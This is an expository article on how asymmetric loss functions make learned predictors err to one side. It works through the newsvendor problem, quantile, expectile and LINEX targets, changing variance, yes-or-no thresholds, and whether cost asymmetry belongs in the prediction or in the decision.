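# One-sided error from asymmetric loss functions in learned predictions

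## What one-sided error is and how a loss function produces it

One-sided error is prediction error that is more frequent or larger on one side of the outcome than on the other. A common cause is a loss function that penalizes errors in one direction more than equally large errors in the other. If it penalizes underestimates more, a predictor trained on it learns to overestimate, and vice versa.

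A planner has to order a perishable product before knowing demand. Each unit of shortage costs 4 dollars in lost business, and each unit of surplus costs 1 dollar. Daily demand is between 50 and 150 units, with every level equally likely, so expected demand is 100. An order of 100 is too small, because the 101st unit is about equally likely to sell, which saves 4 dollars, or go to waste, which costs 1. Adding units remains worthwhile until the order reaches 130, where the chance of selling another unit has dropped to one in five and the expected saving (0.2 × 4) equals the expected waste (0.8 × 1).

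Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who must decide each morning how many papers to stock. Francis Edgeworth studied a version in 1888, in which a bank chooses its cash reserves. A teaching note from MIT OpenCourseWare gives the general rule, which is to stop ordering once the chance of selling the next unit falls below the cost of a surplus unit divided by the combined cost of a surplus unit and a missed sale. In its example, a seller loses $25 on each missed sale of an ornament and $15 on each ornament left over, so the threshold is 15/40, or 0.375. The eighth ornament has a 25% chance of selling, so the seller stops at seven, slightly above the expected demand of 6.6.

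The larger order cuts the planner's average daily cost from 62.50 dollars to 40 dollars, but it is less accurate. It differs from demand by an average of 34 units, compared with 25 for an order of 100.

The planner's predictive distribution is the set of probabilities given to every possible outcome, here equal weight on everything from 50 to 150. A point prediction is a single number that someone reports in place of that distribution. If the planner tells a supplier "130", that is a point prediction. Its signed error is the prediction minus the outcome, so it is +40 when customers want 90 units and −15 when they want 145. Bias is the average signed error, which is +30 here because demand averages 100. The term describes the predictor's output and does not imply irrationality, since the planner can do the sums correctly and still have a bias of +30.

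A loss function assigns a penalty to each prediction once the outcome is known. If *e* is the signed error, the planner's loss is *e* dollars when *e* is positive and 4 × |*e*| dollars when *e* is negative. This loss is asymmetric because it penalises an overestimate and an equally large underestimate differently. The usual measures of accuracy, squared error and absolute error, are symmetric. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, counted the measures used in a year of leading journals in forecasting, statistics, econometrics and meteorology and found that squared error was the most popular. Under the planner's loss, the best point prediction is the 80% quantile, the value below which 80% of outcomes fall.

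### Belief, report and action

Suppose an auditor sees only the planner's orders and the demand that followed, over a thousand days. The ledger has about 800 surpluses and 200 shortages, with an average error of +30. Planners who reason in quite different ways could have produced the same ledger, so the auditor can't conclude from it that this planner is too optimistic about demand.

| | Demand the planner expects | Figure the planner reports | Units ordered |
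|---|---|---|---|
| Biased belief | 130 | 130 | 130 |
| Biased report | 100 | 130 | 130 |
| Cautious action | 100 | 100 | 130 |

A planner with a biased belief wrongly thinks demand runs from 80 to 180 and orders the middle of that range, 130, without considering costs. A planner who gives a biased report knows the true range but gives the warehouse a figure that already includes a safety margin. A cautious planner forecasts 100 and adds the margin only to the order, which is 130.

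A forecaster can give a biased report honestly. Gneiting quotes the economists Engelberg, Manski and Williams, who point out that forecasters surveyed for their "best prediction" are not told what "best" means. Some may answer with the mean of their distribution and some with the median, while others, who consider errors in one direction worse, may give a quantile further out. The philosopher Michael Bratman separates belief from acceptance in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context* (1992). Practical pressures can make it reasonable to take a proposition as given in one context and not in another, whatever one believes. So the planner may take 130 as given when filling the warehouse and go back to 100 when estimating the year's sales.

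Cautious action on a correct belief can look like error. Efferson, McKay and Fehr (2020), in *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs*, describe a bet that pays 10,000 dollars with probability 0.01 and loses one dollar otherwise. Someone who knows these odds exactly should accept, since the bet is worth about 99 dollars on average, but will lose 99 times in 100. Efferson and colleagues therefore distinguish beliefs in error, which go beyond the evidence, from choices in error. They divide choices in error into those that were poor given what the person knew and those that merely turned out badly. The bettor's losing choices are of the second kind, as is a walker's choice to step around a stick that might have been a snake.

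*Asymmetric loss functions*, a teaching note for statistics students, uses the example of deciding how many pieces of cake to order for an uncertain number of guests. Most people, it observes, order extra. The note treats this as a matter of predicting too many or too few, which confuses belief with action, because a host who orders 45 pieces may fully expect 40 guests.

A record of one-sided errors reveals little about what caused them, according to the analysis in *The Subtleties of Error Management* (McKay and Efferson, 2010). The paper concerns evolved human judgement and models someone choosing between two actions without knowing which of two states of the world obtains. One of the two possible mistakes may be worse than the other. The person can become readier to avoid the worse mistake by thinking the state in which it can occur more probable, by thinking it more probable that the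 mistakes differ in severity at all, or by thinking that they differ by more. Each of these changes has the same visible effect, as do infinitely many combinations of them. McKay and Efferson conclude that behaviour leaves the underlying cognition "radically underdetermined".

A planner who overestimates demand and underestimates the cost of shortage can leave the same ledger as a colleague who has both right. For example, a planner who believes that demand runs from 60 to 160, and that a missing unit costs only two and a third times as much as a spare one, will also order exactly 130.

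The two planners' order records differ once circumstances change. If the cost of a missing unit falls to 1 dollar, the cautious planner can order 100 the next morning, while the planner with the biased belief keeps ordering 130. Written forecasts can distinguish them sooner, because the cautious planner's forecasts are right on average even though the orders are not. Telling a biased belief from a biased report takes further evidence, such as the planner's full probability distribution or a candid answer to a question about it.

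### What learning adds

A predictor can learn a margin that nobody calculated. Suppose a program stores one number, its prediction of demand, which starts at 100. After each day, gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, moves the number a little in the direction that would have lowered that day's loss. The steeper the loss, the further the number moves. Under the planner's loss, a day of shortage therefore moves the number up four times as far as a day of surplus moves it down.

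When the stored number is 100, shortages and surpluses are equally frequent, so it moves up by an average of 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 steps per day. At 140, where only one day in ten brings a shortage, it moves down by an average of half a step. At 130 the upward and downward movements balance, so the number stays close to that value. The program stores only this number, not a separate expected demand of 100 and a margin of 30.

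Selection can produce the same result more crudely. Suppose many programs each make a fixed prediction, and a repeated process discards those with the highest losses and copies the rest with small random changes. The survivors' predictions will cluster near 130. McKay and Efferson illustrate the principle with a winnower, a farm machine that blows light chaff away from heavier grain. If losing wheat is worse than leaving chaff in the grain, the operator turns the blower down, accepting more errors in total to make fewer of the worse kind. The blower's setting reflects a judgement about which error is worse, but the machine has no beliefs about wheat. McKay and Efferson add that reasoning from selection is often better at predicting which behaviour will evolve than at predicting the mechanism behind it.

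A learned predictor does not fit neatly into the table of planners. There may be no clear answer to whether its 130 is a mistaken belief or a padded report, because the loss depends only on the final number, so training never required the predictor to represent the expectation and the margin separately. A large network might do so anyway.

A user also cannot recover the expectation by subtracting a constant. *Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss* (1997), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, shows that the best bias generally varies over time because it depends on features of the distribution beyond its mean, such as its spread. If the planner's demand ranged only from 75 to 125 in the quiet season, expected demand would still be 100, but the best order would be 115. A predictor that learned to recognise the season would reduce its margin from 30 to 15, so its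 "predicted demand" would fall by 15 units even though average demand had not changed.

A person who reads 130 under that heading will probably take it for a best guess. A buyer who does so, and who knows that demand can vary by 50 units either way, might sensibly add 30 units to allow for the cost of shortages. The buyer would then order 160 units, although demand never exceeds 150. The average daily cost would rise to 60 dollars, removing almost all the benefit of allowing for the asymmetry, even though the predictor and the buyer each adjusted correctly for the costs.

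### Which way the sign points

If signed error is defined as prediction minus outcome, a positive error is an overestimate and a negative error is an underestimate. Gneiting subtracts in this order, but many forecasters do the opposite. Green and Tashman (2008), in *Should We Define Forecast Error as E = F - A Or E = A - F?*, asked members of the International Institute of Forecasters which order to use. Green and Tashman (2009), in *Percentage Error*, recalled that respondents had made good arguments for both. Either order works if everyone keeps to it. Mixing them up does little harm with a symmetric loss such as squared error, which ignores the sign, but with an asymmetric loss it puts the heavier penalty on the wrong side.

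Models used in engine maintenance predict remaining useful life, the time an engine can still run before it fails. *Predictive Maintenance* (2026), a study of combat aircraft engines, explains that an overestimate leads to late maintenance and possibly a failure in flight, while an underestimate leads to replacing parts too soon. A widely used NASA score therefore penalises overestimates more heavily. If *d* is the predicted life minus the actual life, the penalty is exp(*d*/10) − 1 when *d* is zero or positive and exp(−*d*/13) − 1 when it is negative. An overestimate of 30 operating cycles adds about 19 points to the score, compared with about 9 for an underestimate of the same size.

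*Bayesian Deep Learning for Remaining Useful Life Estimation* (2024) describes late predictions as those with an error above zero and says they are penalized more, which matches its formula. *Calibrating Prediction Timeliness Through Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization for Remaining Useful Life Prediction* (2026) gives the same formula with the same order of subtraction, but describes late predictions as negative errors, which underestimate remaining life. It says these receive the steeper penalty, although its formula penalizes positive errors more steeply. *An empirical evaluation of attention-based multi-head models* (2021) defines the error as true life minus predicted life but still calls positive errors late, although a positive error under that definition means the predicted life was too short.

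These slips may not be in the papers' code. But a reader who built a training loss from the 2026 paper's wording would penalize underestimates more heavily than overestimates, and the resulting model would tend to overestimate how long an engine has left to run.

A reversed sign can be correct. *SARNet* (2025) uses the score from a 2012 prognostics competition, which reverses the order of subtraction in NASA's score. It subtracts predicted life from true life and divides by true life to get a percentage error, so overestimates are negative. Unlike in NASA's score, higher values are better, and a perfect prediction scores 1. A 20% overestimate scores about 0.06 and a 20% underestimate scores 0.5, so the competition score, like NASA's, penalizes overestimates of engine life more heavily.

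Words such as "conservative", like "late", can be ambiguous about whether a prediction is too high or too low. A conservative estimate of engine life is low, but a conservative estimate of demand is high when a planner wants to avoid shortages. The surest way to check which error a loss function penalizes more is to compute the loss for an overestimate and an underestimate of equal size before training.

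Anyone building or judging such a predictor first has to find out which prediction minimizes the expected loss. The next steps are to choose whether to build the asymmetry into the prediction or leave it to the decision based on that prediction, and then to train and select a model. Once the predictor is running, tests on its errors can establish whether they lean to one side. Finding out why requires a separate inquiry, since a loss function is only one possible cause. Much the same steps apply to evolved and human judgement, forecasts of hazards and AI progress, learned reward estimates used to train other systems, and the grading of language models, where a wrong answer and an admission of ignorance can carry different penalties.

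## Working out which prediction a loss rewards

Every loss function has a target, the feature of the predictive distribution that minimizes the expected loss. Finding it means writing down the loss for each possible error, averaging those losses over the predictive distribution, setting the derivative of the average to zero, and solving for the prediction. Statisticians call the solution the Bayes rule. Gneiting explains that it is the mean under squared error and the median under absolute error.

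The harm an error does depends on the decision that relies on the prediction. Granger (1999), in *Outline of forecast theory using generalized cost functions*, observes that reaching an airport ten minutes early has different consequences from reaching it ten minutes late. Pearse, Cressie and Gunawan (2024), in *Optimal prediction of positive-valued spatial processes*, describe an official who needs to know how high a river will rise. An underestimate can result in deaths, while an overestimate leads to unnecessary evacuations and too many sandbags. They argue that squared error suits only cases where overestimates and underestimates are equally harmful.

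Only the relative size of the costs matters, because multiplying them all by the same positive number does not change the best prediction. Costs of 4 dollars and 1 dollar therefore give the same best prediction as costs of 400 dollars and 100 dollars.

Suppose the planner's daily demand now follows a normal distribution with a mean of 100 units and a standard deviation of 10. A missing unit still costs four times as much as a spare one. In the formulas below, *Y* is the outcome, *p* is the prediction, *u* is the cost per unit of underestimate and *o* is the cost per unit of overestimate. E[…] is the average over the predictive distribution.

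### Linear loss and the quantile

If the cost is proportional to the size of the error, the expected loss is

*o* × E[max(*p* − *Y*, 0)] + *u* × E[max(*Y* − *p*, 0)].

The first average is the expected surplus and the second is the expected shortage. Raising *p* slightly increases the surplus whenever demand is below *p* and reduces the shortage whenever demand is above it. If *F*(*p*) is the probability that demand is at most *p*, the derivative of the expected loss is

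*o* × *F*(*p*) − *u* × (1 − *F*(*p*)).

Setting the derivative to zero gives *F*(*p*) = *u*/(*u* + *o*), so the best prediction is the quantile at that level. This point is a minimum because the derivative is negative below it and positive above it.

With costs of 4 and 1, the level is 4/5. The 80% quantile of a normal distribution is about 0.842 standard deviations above the mean, so the planner should predict 108.4. The average daily cost is then about 14 dollars, compared with 20 dollars for a prediction of 100.

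This derivation does not need a normal distribution. *Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss* points out that anyone who can draw the cumulative distribution can read the answer from the horizontal axis.

### Squared loss and the expectile

Sometimes each additional unit of error costs more than the last. A shop that runs out a little early may lose a few sales, while one that is empty by noon may lose regular customers. Squaring the errors before weighting them is one way to represent this. The expected loss becomes

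*o* × E[max(*p* − *Y*, 0)²] + *u* × E[max(*Y* − *p*, 0)²],

and its derivative is

2*o* × E[max(*p* − *Y*, 0)] − 2*u* × E[max(*Y* − *p*, 0)].

At the best prediction, the expected surplus multiplied by *o* equals the expected shortage multiplied by *u*. This prediction is the expectile at level *u*/(*u* + *o*). When *u* and *o* are equal, the expected surplus equals the expected shortage, which happens only at the mean.

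A quantile depends on how many outcomes lie on each side of it, while an expectile also depends on how far away they lie. If the busiest tenth of days became twice as busy, the 80% quantile would not change, but the expectile would rise.

For a normal distribution, write the prediction as the mean plus *t* standard deviations. Let Φ(*t*) be the share of a standard normal distribution below *t*, and let φ(*t*) be its density there. In units of the standard deviation, the expected surplus is *t*Φ(*t*) + φ(*t*), and the expected shortage is smaller by exactly *t*. Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *Soft (Gaussian CDE) regression models and loss functions*, combines these into one equation for any cost ratio. For 4:1 it reduces to

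*t*Φ(*t*) + φ(*t*) = 4*t*/3.

The equation has no closed-form solution, but solving it numerically gives *t* ≈ 0.549 and a prediction of about 105.5. The expected surplus there is 7.32 units and the expected shortage is 1.83, a quarter as much. Since the equation contains neither the mean nor the standard deviation, it has to be solved only once for each cost ratio.

The same 4:1 weighting therefore adds 8.4 units under linear loss but only 5.5 under squared loss. Demand falls below 105.5 on about 71% of days, so a planner who wants enough stock on 80% of days cannot get it by weighting squared shortages by 4.

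### LINEX loss

LINEX loss grows exponentially on one side of zero error and roughly linearly on the other. According to Dixit, Holan and Wikle (2024), in *Incorporating Asymmetric Loss for Real Estate Prediction with Area-level Spatial Data*, Varian introduced it in the 1970s for assessing property values. With signed error *e* = *p* − *Y*, the version that penalizes underestimates more heavily is

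exp(−*ae*) + *ae* − 1, where *a* is positive.

The sign of the parameter needs checking. *Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss* subtracts the prediction from the outcome, so a positive parameter there also penalizes underestimates more than overestimates. Dixit and colleagues subtract in the opposite order but keep the same sign in the exponent, so a positive parameter in their formula penalizes overestimates more.

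The expected loss is

exp(−*ap*) × E[exp(*aY*)] + *a*(*p* − E[*Y*]) − 1,

and its derivative is

*a* − *a* × exp(−*ap*) × E[exp(*aY*)].

This is zero when exp(*ap*) equals E[exp(*aY*)], so the best prediction is

*p* = (1/*a*) × log E[exp(*aY*)].

For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, E[exp(*aY*)] is exp(*a*μ + *a*²σ²/2). Taking the logarithm and dividing by *a* gives μ + *a*σ²/2. With *a* = 0.1, the planner predicts 100 + 0.1 × 100/2 = 105.

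For other distributions, Dixit and colleagues approximate the answer by simulation: they draw many possible outcomes, average exp(*aY*) over the draws, take the logarithm of the average and divide by *a*. When a loss gives no convenient formula for the best prediction, as with the NASA engine score, the expected loss can be minimized numerically.

Under LINEX loss, the ratio of the penalty for an underestimate to the penalty for an equally large overestimate depends on the size of the error. With *a* = 0.1, the penalty for an underestimate is only about 7% larger when the error is one unit. It is about twice as large at 10 units, nearly four times as large at 20 and nearly eight times as large at 30. The planner's 4:1 ratio therefore does not determine *a*.

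Dixit and colleagues describe choosing *a* as challenging. One approach is to ask someone who knows the costs. Trying many values and keeping the one with the lowest expected loss does not work, in their view. The normal case shows one reason, since the lowest achievable expected loss there is *a*²σ²/2, which shrinks towards zero as *a* does, whatever the real costs are. Another approach in the literature is to adjust *a* until the prediction matches a chosen quantile. To match a quantile of 108.4, the planner would need *a* ≈ 0.168.

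### What happens when the spread doubles

If the standard deviation rises from 10 to 20 while expected demand remains 100, all three predictions rise, but by different amounts.

| Loss | Target | Best prediction, standard deviation 10 | Best prediction, standard deviation 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 4:1 | 80% quantile | 108.4 | 116.8 |
| Squared, 4:1 | 0.8 expectile | 105.5 | 111.0 |
| LINEX, *a* = 0.1 | Mean plus *a* times half the variance | 105.0 | 120.0 |

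The margin above the mean doubles under linear and squared loss. It quadruples under LINEX loss, from 5 to 20, so the LINEX prediction goes from the lowest of the three to the highest.

Granger attributes the difference to how costs change when errors are scaled. Doubling every error doubles every linear cost and quadruples every squared cost. Because all costs change by the same factor in each case, doubling the spread has the same effect as measuring demand in units half the size, and the margin stays the same number of standard deviations. LINEX costs do not change by a common factor, because on the exponential side, doubling a large error multiplies its cost by more than doubling a small one. For a normal distribution, the LINEX margin is proportional to the variance, so it quadruples when the standard deviation doubles.

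A LINEX parameter chosen to match a quantile at one level of uncertainty will therefore not match it at another. With *a* = 0.168, the planner's prediction would rise from 108.4 to about 133.7 if the standard deviation doubled, well above the new 80% quantile of 116.8. The parameter also depends on the unit of measurement. If the planner starts counting demand in tens, *a* must change from 0.1 to 1 to represent the same costs.

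### When the margin should change over time

In *Prediction with a Generalized Cost of Error Function* (2001, first published in 1969), Granger suggested allowing for asymmetric costs by adding a constant to the usual forecast. The abstract calls this "useful, although suboptimal", but it is optimal for one important class of series.

In a Gaussian process, any collection of values from the series has a joint normal distribution, so past values can change the expected next value but not the spread of outcomes around it. Suppose the forecaster predicts the expected value plus a margin *m*, and the outcome is the expected value plus a surprise *x*. The signed error is then *m* − *x*. If *x* has the same distribution every day, the same *m* minimizes the expected loss every day. If *x* has a standard deviation of 10, the planner's best margin under linear loss is 8.4, whether expected demand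 is 100 or 300.

Peter Christoffersen and Francis Diebold extended this result to series whose variance changes in *Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss*. They noted that economic and financial data often have calm and volatile periods, which a Gaussian process rules out. If the next value is normally distributed given the past, the best margin still does not depend on the expected value, but it now depends on the current variance. For the planner, it is 0.842 times the current standard deviation under linear loss and *a*/2 times the current variance under LINEX. If the distribution is not normal, its other features, such as skewness, can also affect the margin.

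A constant margin based on the average variance can be worse than no margin. Suppose the planner uses LINEX with *a* = 0.1 and always adds 5 units, the right margin for a standard deviation of 10. Christoffersen and Diebold's formulas give the following expected losses.

| Current standard deviation | Best margin | Constant margin of 5 | No margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
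| 20 | 2.00 | 3.98 | 6.39 |

In the calm period, the best margin is 1.25 units, so adding nothing gives a lower loss than adding 5. The two losses are equal at a standard deviation of about 6.9. In the volatile period, the constant margin is much better than none, but its loss is about twice that of the best margin.

How much a changing margin helps in practice depends on the loss and the data. Hernández-Orallo compared a single shift with margins calculated for each case, using 20 datasets, three kinds of prediction model and a range of cost ratios. Under linear loss, a single shift fitted to the training data did about as well as the individual margins, and making no adjustment gave the worst result on every dataset. Under squared loss, the individual margins did better, which he attributes to the heavy penalty for large errors in the wrong direction.

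### Changing predictions of an unchanging mean

A series can have a mean that nobody can forecast and still call for a different prediction each day. Gneiting uses a simulated series of this kind, with parameter values taken from Christoffersen and Diebold. Each value has an expected value of zero whatever happened before, so someone minimizing squared error would predict zero every day. The variance, however, follows a rule:

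tomorrow's variance = 0.05 + 0.20 × (today's value)² + 0.75 × (today's variance).

In a GARCH model, large movements in either direction make further large movements more likely. Suppose that in one such model today's variance is 1. Tomorrow's variance will be 2.6 if today's value is 3 or −3, and 0.8 if today's value is 0. A forecaster with a 4:1 linear loss should predict about 1.36 in the first case and about 0.75 in the second.

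In some series, past values don't show whether tomorrow's value will be positive or negative, but they do show how far from zero it is likely to be. The abstract of the 1994 version of *Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss* describes such a series as "non-trivially forecastable under asymmetric loss", even though it is white noise, meaning that its values are uncorrelated over time. An auditor who knew only that the mean never changes might mistake a forecaster's daily revisions for a reaction to noise.

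### Yes-or-no decisions

Some predictions lead to a choice between acting and not acting, such as whether to evacuate a town. Let *o* be the cost of a false alarm, *u* the cost of a miss and *q* the probability of the event. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *q*) × *o*, and not acting has an expected cost of *q* × *u*. Acting is cheaper when

*q* > *o*/(*o* + *u*).

The threshold is 20% if the loss from a miss is four times the loss from a false alarm, and 50% if the losses are equal. The newsvendor rule applies the same threshold to each unit of stock in turn.

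Babii, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Binary Choice with Asymmetric Loss in a Data-Rich Environment*, give a version that also counts the payoffs from correct decisions. The cost of each error is then the difference in payoff between the wrong decision and the right one. One of their examples is a bank deciding whether to refuse a loan because the borrower may default. Refusing a good loan (a false alarm) loses the profit on it, and granting a bad one (a miss) loses money. If the profit is 500 dollars and the loss is 9,500, the bank should refuse when the probability of default exceeds 5%. If the loss is 4,500 dollars instead, the threshold is 10%. Two applicants with the same probability of default can therefore receive different decisions if the potential profit or loss on their loans differs.

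Like the cautious planner, an official who follows this rule will make one-sided errors even if the probabilities are accurate. When the probability of a flood is just above 20%, nearly four in five evacuations will turn out to be unnecessary.

### Symmetric losses can also produce bias

Absolute error is the linear case with *u* = *o*, so its target is the 50% quantile, or median. The median equals the mean for a normal distribution, but the two differ in skewed data, where a predictor that minimizes absolute error will be biased even though its loss is symmetric.

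Gneiting demonstrates this by squaring the values of his simulated series to represent a volatile asset price. Most of the squared values are small and a few are very large, so the median is 0.455 times the mean. One forecaster, the "statistician", knows the true mean for each day and predicts it. Another, the "pessimist", predicts 0.05 every day. Over 100,000 forecasts, the pessimist's average absolute error is 0.96, slightly better than the statistician's 0.97. Predicting the true median each day gives 0.86. The statistician's average squared error is 5.07, compared with 7.61 for the pessimist.

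Percentage errors can also favor predictions that are too low or too high. Absolute percentage error divides the size of the error by the outcome. When the outcome is positive, a prediction just above zero can be wrong by at most about 100%, but an overestimate can be wrong by thousands of percent. In Gneiting's simulation, the pessimist's average percentage error is about one-eighteenth of the statistician's. Dividing by the prediction instead favors high forecasts, and a forecaster who always predicts 5 then has a lower average error than both. In three business surveys that Gneiting cites, published between 1995 and 2007, 44% to 52% of respondents used absolute percentage error.

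Even squared error can be lopsided when the predicted quantity is always positive. Pearse and colleagues compare predictions that are too high and too low by the same factor, which they consider the natural comparison for such quantities. Predicting twice the true value produces four times the squared error of predicting half of it. The best prediction is still the mean, so it remains unbiased.

### Wrong costs and wrong distributions

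The best bias for one set of costs can be expensive under another. Suppose the planner predicts 108.4 because shortages used to cost four times as much as surpluses, but a missing unit and a spare one now cost 1 dollar each. Predicting 108.4 now costs about 10.65 dollars a day on average, while predicting 100 would cost 7.98. If a spare unit instead costs 4 dollars and a missing one costs 1, predicting 108.4 costs about 39 dollars a day on average, compared with 20 for predicting 100 and 14 for the best prediction, 91.6.

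The predictive distribution also has to be right. If the planner assumes a standard deviation of 10 when it is really 20, the prediction of 108.4 is only the 66% quantile of demand. Shortages then occur on about 34% of days instead of the intended 20%, although the planner has the right costs and average demand.

Some losses depend more than others on the exact shape of the distribution. Granger writes that when costs scale the way linear and squared costs do, a model of the mean and standard deviation should give a relevant point forecast, provided the distribution's shape does not change. LINEX loss requires a complete specification of the distribution.

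Two simple distributions show how much shape can affect the LINEX target. In the first, demand is 95 with 80% probability and 120 with 20% probability. In the second, it is 105 with 80% probability and 80 with 20% probability. Both have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, like the planner's normal distribution. With *a* = 0.1, the LINEX target is 106.7 for the first and 103.0 for the second, while the normal formula gives 105 for both.

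For some distributions, LINEX has no useful target. If demand follows a lognormal distribution, whose logarithm is normal, E[exp(*aY*)] is infinite for any positive *a*. Every prediction then has infinite expected loss, so expected loss cannot be used to choose among them. A program that estimates the target from a finite sample will still return a number, but that number will depend heavily on the largest value in the sample.

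## Deciding whether the asymmetry belongs in the prediction or the decision

A planner who knows the costs of shortages and surpluses can train a model to predict the whole distribution of demand, then use the costs to choose the order. Alternatively, the planner can put the costs into the training loss, so that the model outputs the order directly. With the planner's normally distributed demand and 4:1 costs, a perfect model leads to an order of 108.4 either way. The two approaches differ in what else the output can be used for and in what happens when the model is wrong.

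### Should costs affect beliefs?

A general has to estimate the strength of an enemy army. Underestimating it could lose the war, while overestimating it mostly wastes effort. Some people conclude that the general should not want an unbiased estimate. Others reply that the general should believe whatever the evidence supports and then take heavy precautions, because the consequences of an error should affect actions rather than beliefs.

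Both sides would send the same number of troops, so part of the dispute is about what "estimate" means. No single number, not even the mean, is best under every loss function. The asymmetry belongs in the estimate if the estimate is a single number for a particular purpose, but not if it is a statement of what the general believes.

Whether the asymmetry is in the prediction or the decision matters when someone uses the prediction again. Suppose a general thinks the enemy has about 6,000 soldiers but plans the defenses for 8,000 to be safe. The enemy then offers surrender terms worth accepting only if its army is larger than 7,000. A general who has come to believe the figure of 8,000 will surrender, probably to an army too small to justify it. Overestimating the enemy was the safer error when planning the defenses, but it is the more dangerous one when deciding whether to surrender.

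### Reasons to keep the costs separate

One predicted distribution of demand can serve users with different costs. Suppose a shop, a clinic and a bakery face the same demand, but a missing unit costs 4 times as much as a spare one for the shop, 99 times as much for the clinic and the same for the bakery. Their best orders are 108.4, 123.3 and 100 units, which all three can read from that distribution. A model trained on the shop's costs outputs only 108.4, and the clinic can't calculate 123.3 from that without knowing the mean and spread of demand.

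Costs also change. Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *A graphical analysis of cost-sensitive regression problems*, points out that the cost of extra stock can vary by the week or even the day, depending on how full the warehouse is. When that cost changes, a planner who has a predicted distribution of demand only has to redo the last step, choosing how much to stock.

A demand forecast is also easier to check when it is kept separate from the costs, because the planner can compare the predicted distribution with the demand that followed. Orders alone, like those in the auditor's ledger, don't show whether a mistake came from the forecast or the costs.

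### Reasons to build the costs in

These advantages matter little to a single user whose costs are known and stable. Some systems, such as a program that sends orders straight to a supplier, can accept only one number. And a model that is too simple to describe demand correctly may still learn to choose good orders.

Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*, compared three ways of learning a decision from data:

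- Estimate-then-optimize fits a distribution by maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that make the observed data most probable, and then computes the best decision for that distribution.
- Integrated estimation picks the parameters whose resulting decisions would have cost least on the past data.
- Sample average approximation uses no model of the distribution and picks the decision that would have cost least on the past data.

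A method's regret is the extra expected cost of its decision compared with the best possible decision. If the assumed family of distributions includes the true one and there is enough data, estimate-then-optimize has the lowest regret and sample average approximation the highest. This ranking holds for the whole distribution of regret, not just its average, so large regrets are also least likely under estimate-then-optimize.

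Maximum likelihood makes the most efficient use of the data. Suppose a planner has 50 days of normally distributed demand. If the planner estimates the mean and standard deviation by maximum likelihood and orders the 80% quantile of the fitted distribution, the order has a standard error of about 1.6 units. Sample average approximation uses the 80% quantile of the 50 recorded values, which has a standard error of about 2.0 units. The average regret is about 19 cents a day with the fitted distribution and 29 cents with sample average approximation.

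The ranking reverses when the model family does not include the true distribution. For example, the planner's model might assume a standard deviation of 10 when the true value is 20. Estimate-then-optimize correctly puts the mean at 100, orders 108.4 and costs about 30.75 dollars a day. Integrated estimation can change only the mean, so it raises the mean to 108.4. The order becomes 116.8, which is the best possible and costs about 28 dollars a day. But the model now overstates average demand, which will mislead anyone who uses it for something else.

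Elmachtoub and colleagues simulated ordering problems where a shortage cost 5 and a surplus cost 1, and found that either building these costs into the prediction or applying them afterwards in the decision could work better, even with only 10 to 50 observations. Applying them afterwards worked better when the assumed standard deviations were accurate, but this advantage gradually reversed as the assumptions became less accurate. They caution that a correct model may need many parameters, and that with limited data a simpler, wrong model can do better. The case for building in the costs is therefore strongest when the planner doubts the assumed shape of demand and cannot fit a better one.

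For yes-or-no decisions, Babii and colleagues show that weighting each training example by how serious an error on it would be leads to the same decisions as applying a threshold to the true probability, provided the model is flexible enough. If granting a bad loan costs a bank four times as much as refusing a good one, the bank can either refuse applicants whose probability of default exceeds 20%, or count each default four times in training and refuse applicants whose score exceeds 50%.

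The scores mean different things, however. Among 100 applicants with a 20% chance of default, about 20 default and 80 repay. Counting each default four times gives the two groups equal weight, so the weighted model gives these applicants a score of 50%. A loan officer who reads that as a probability will overestimate the risk by 30 percentage points.

### Adapting a trained model to new costs

Many models already in use were trained on squared error and output a single prediction. Retraining them for each new set of costs can be expensive, and it may be impossible if the training data are gone or the method accepts only one loss. Hernández-Orallo proposes "reframing", which leaves the model unchanged and adjusts its predictions to the current costs.

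The simplest adjustment is to add the same amount to every prediction. His graphical analysis shows the errors of three models on the same ten cases, with underestimates penalized four times as heavily as overestimates. The last column below shows the results after adding to each model's predictions the constant that minimizes its loss on those cases.

| Model | Average absolute error | Total cost, unadjusted | Total cost, best constant added |
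|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82 | 25.3 | 18.0 |
| B | 0.99 | 24.9 | 14.6 |
| C | 1.16 | 15.3 | 15.3 |

Model A is the most accurate and model C the least, but C has the lowest asymmetric loss before any adjustment because it already overestimates. Once each model has its best constant, B has the lowest loss. Ten cases are too few to choose a model, particularly when the constants come from the same cases, but they show why anyone planning to adapt a model should compare losses after the adjustment.

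A more precise method estimates a standard deviation for each prediction, for example from the outcomes of the ten most similar training cases, then treats the outcome as normally distributed and finds the prediction with the lowest expected loss. In Hernández-Orallo's example, a seller earns nothing by quoting more than the buyer will pay, so the seller should usually quote less than the expected value. For two items with expected values of 16.28 and 21.83 and standard deviations of 5.37 and 3.85, quoting the 25% quantile gives prices of 12.66 and 19.23. A flat 20% discount would give 13.02 and 17.46, reducing the price of the more predictable item by more than that of the other.

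He tested five methods on this pricing problem, with the same datasets and kinds of model as in his comparison under linear loss. Leaving the predictions unadjusted was the worst method every time. Adding a constant ranked about fourth on average, and the methods that used individual standard deviations had average ranks between 1.5 and 2.8. The advantage of individual adjustments was clearer here than under linear loss.

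Reframing works less well on a model that already has costs built in, because a single quantile doesn't determine both the average and the spread of demand. An 80% quantile of 108.4 could come from an average demand of 100 with a standard deviation of 10, or from an average of 91.6 with a standard deviation of 20.

### Proper scores can be asymmetric too

Predicting a distribution still leaves some asymmetry, because training and comparing such forecasts requires a loss. The usual choice is a proper scoring rule, whose expected value is lowest for the true distribution. But forecasts are rarely exactly right, and being proper does not determine how a rule ranks two wrong forecasts. *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting* (Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani, 2025) shows that many common proper rules penalize errors in one direction more than errors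 in the other.

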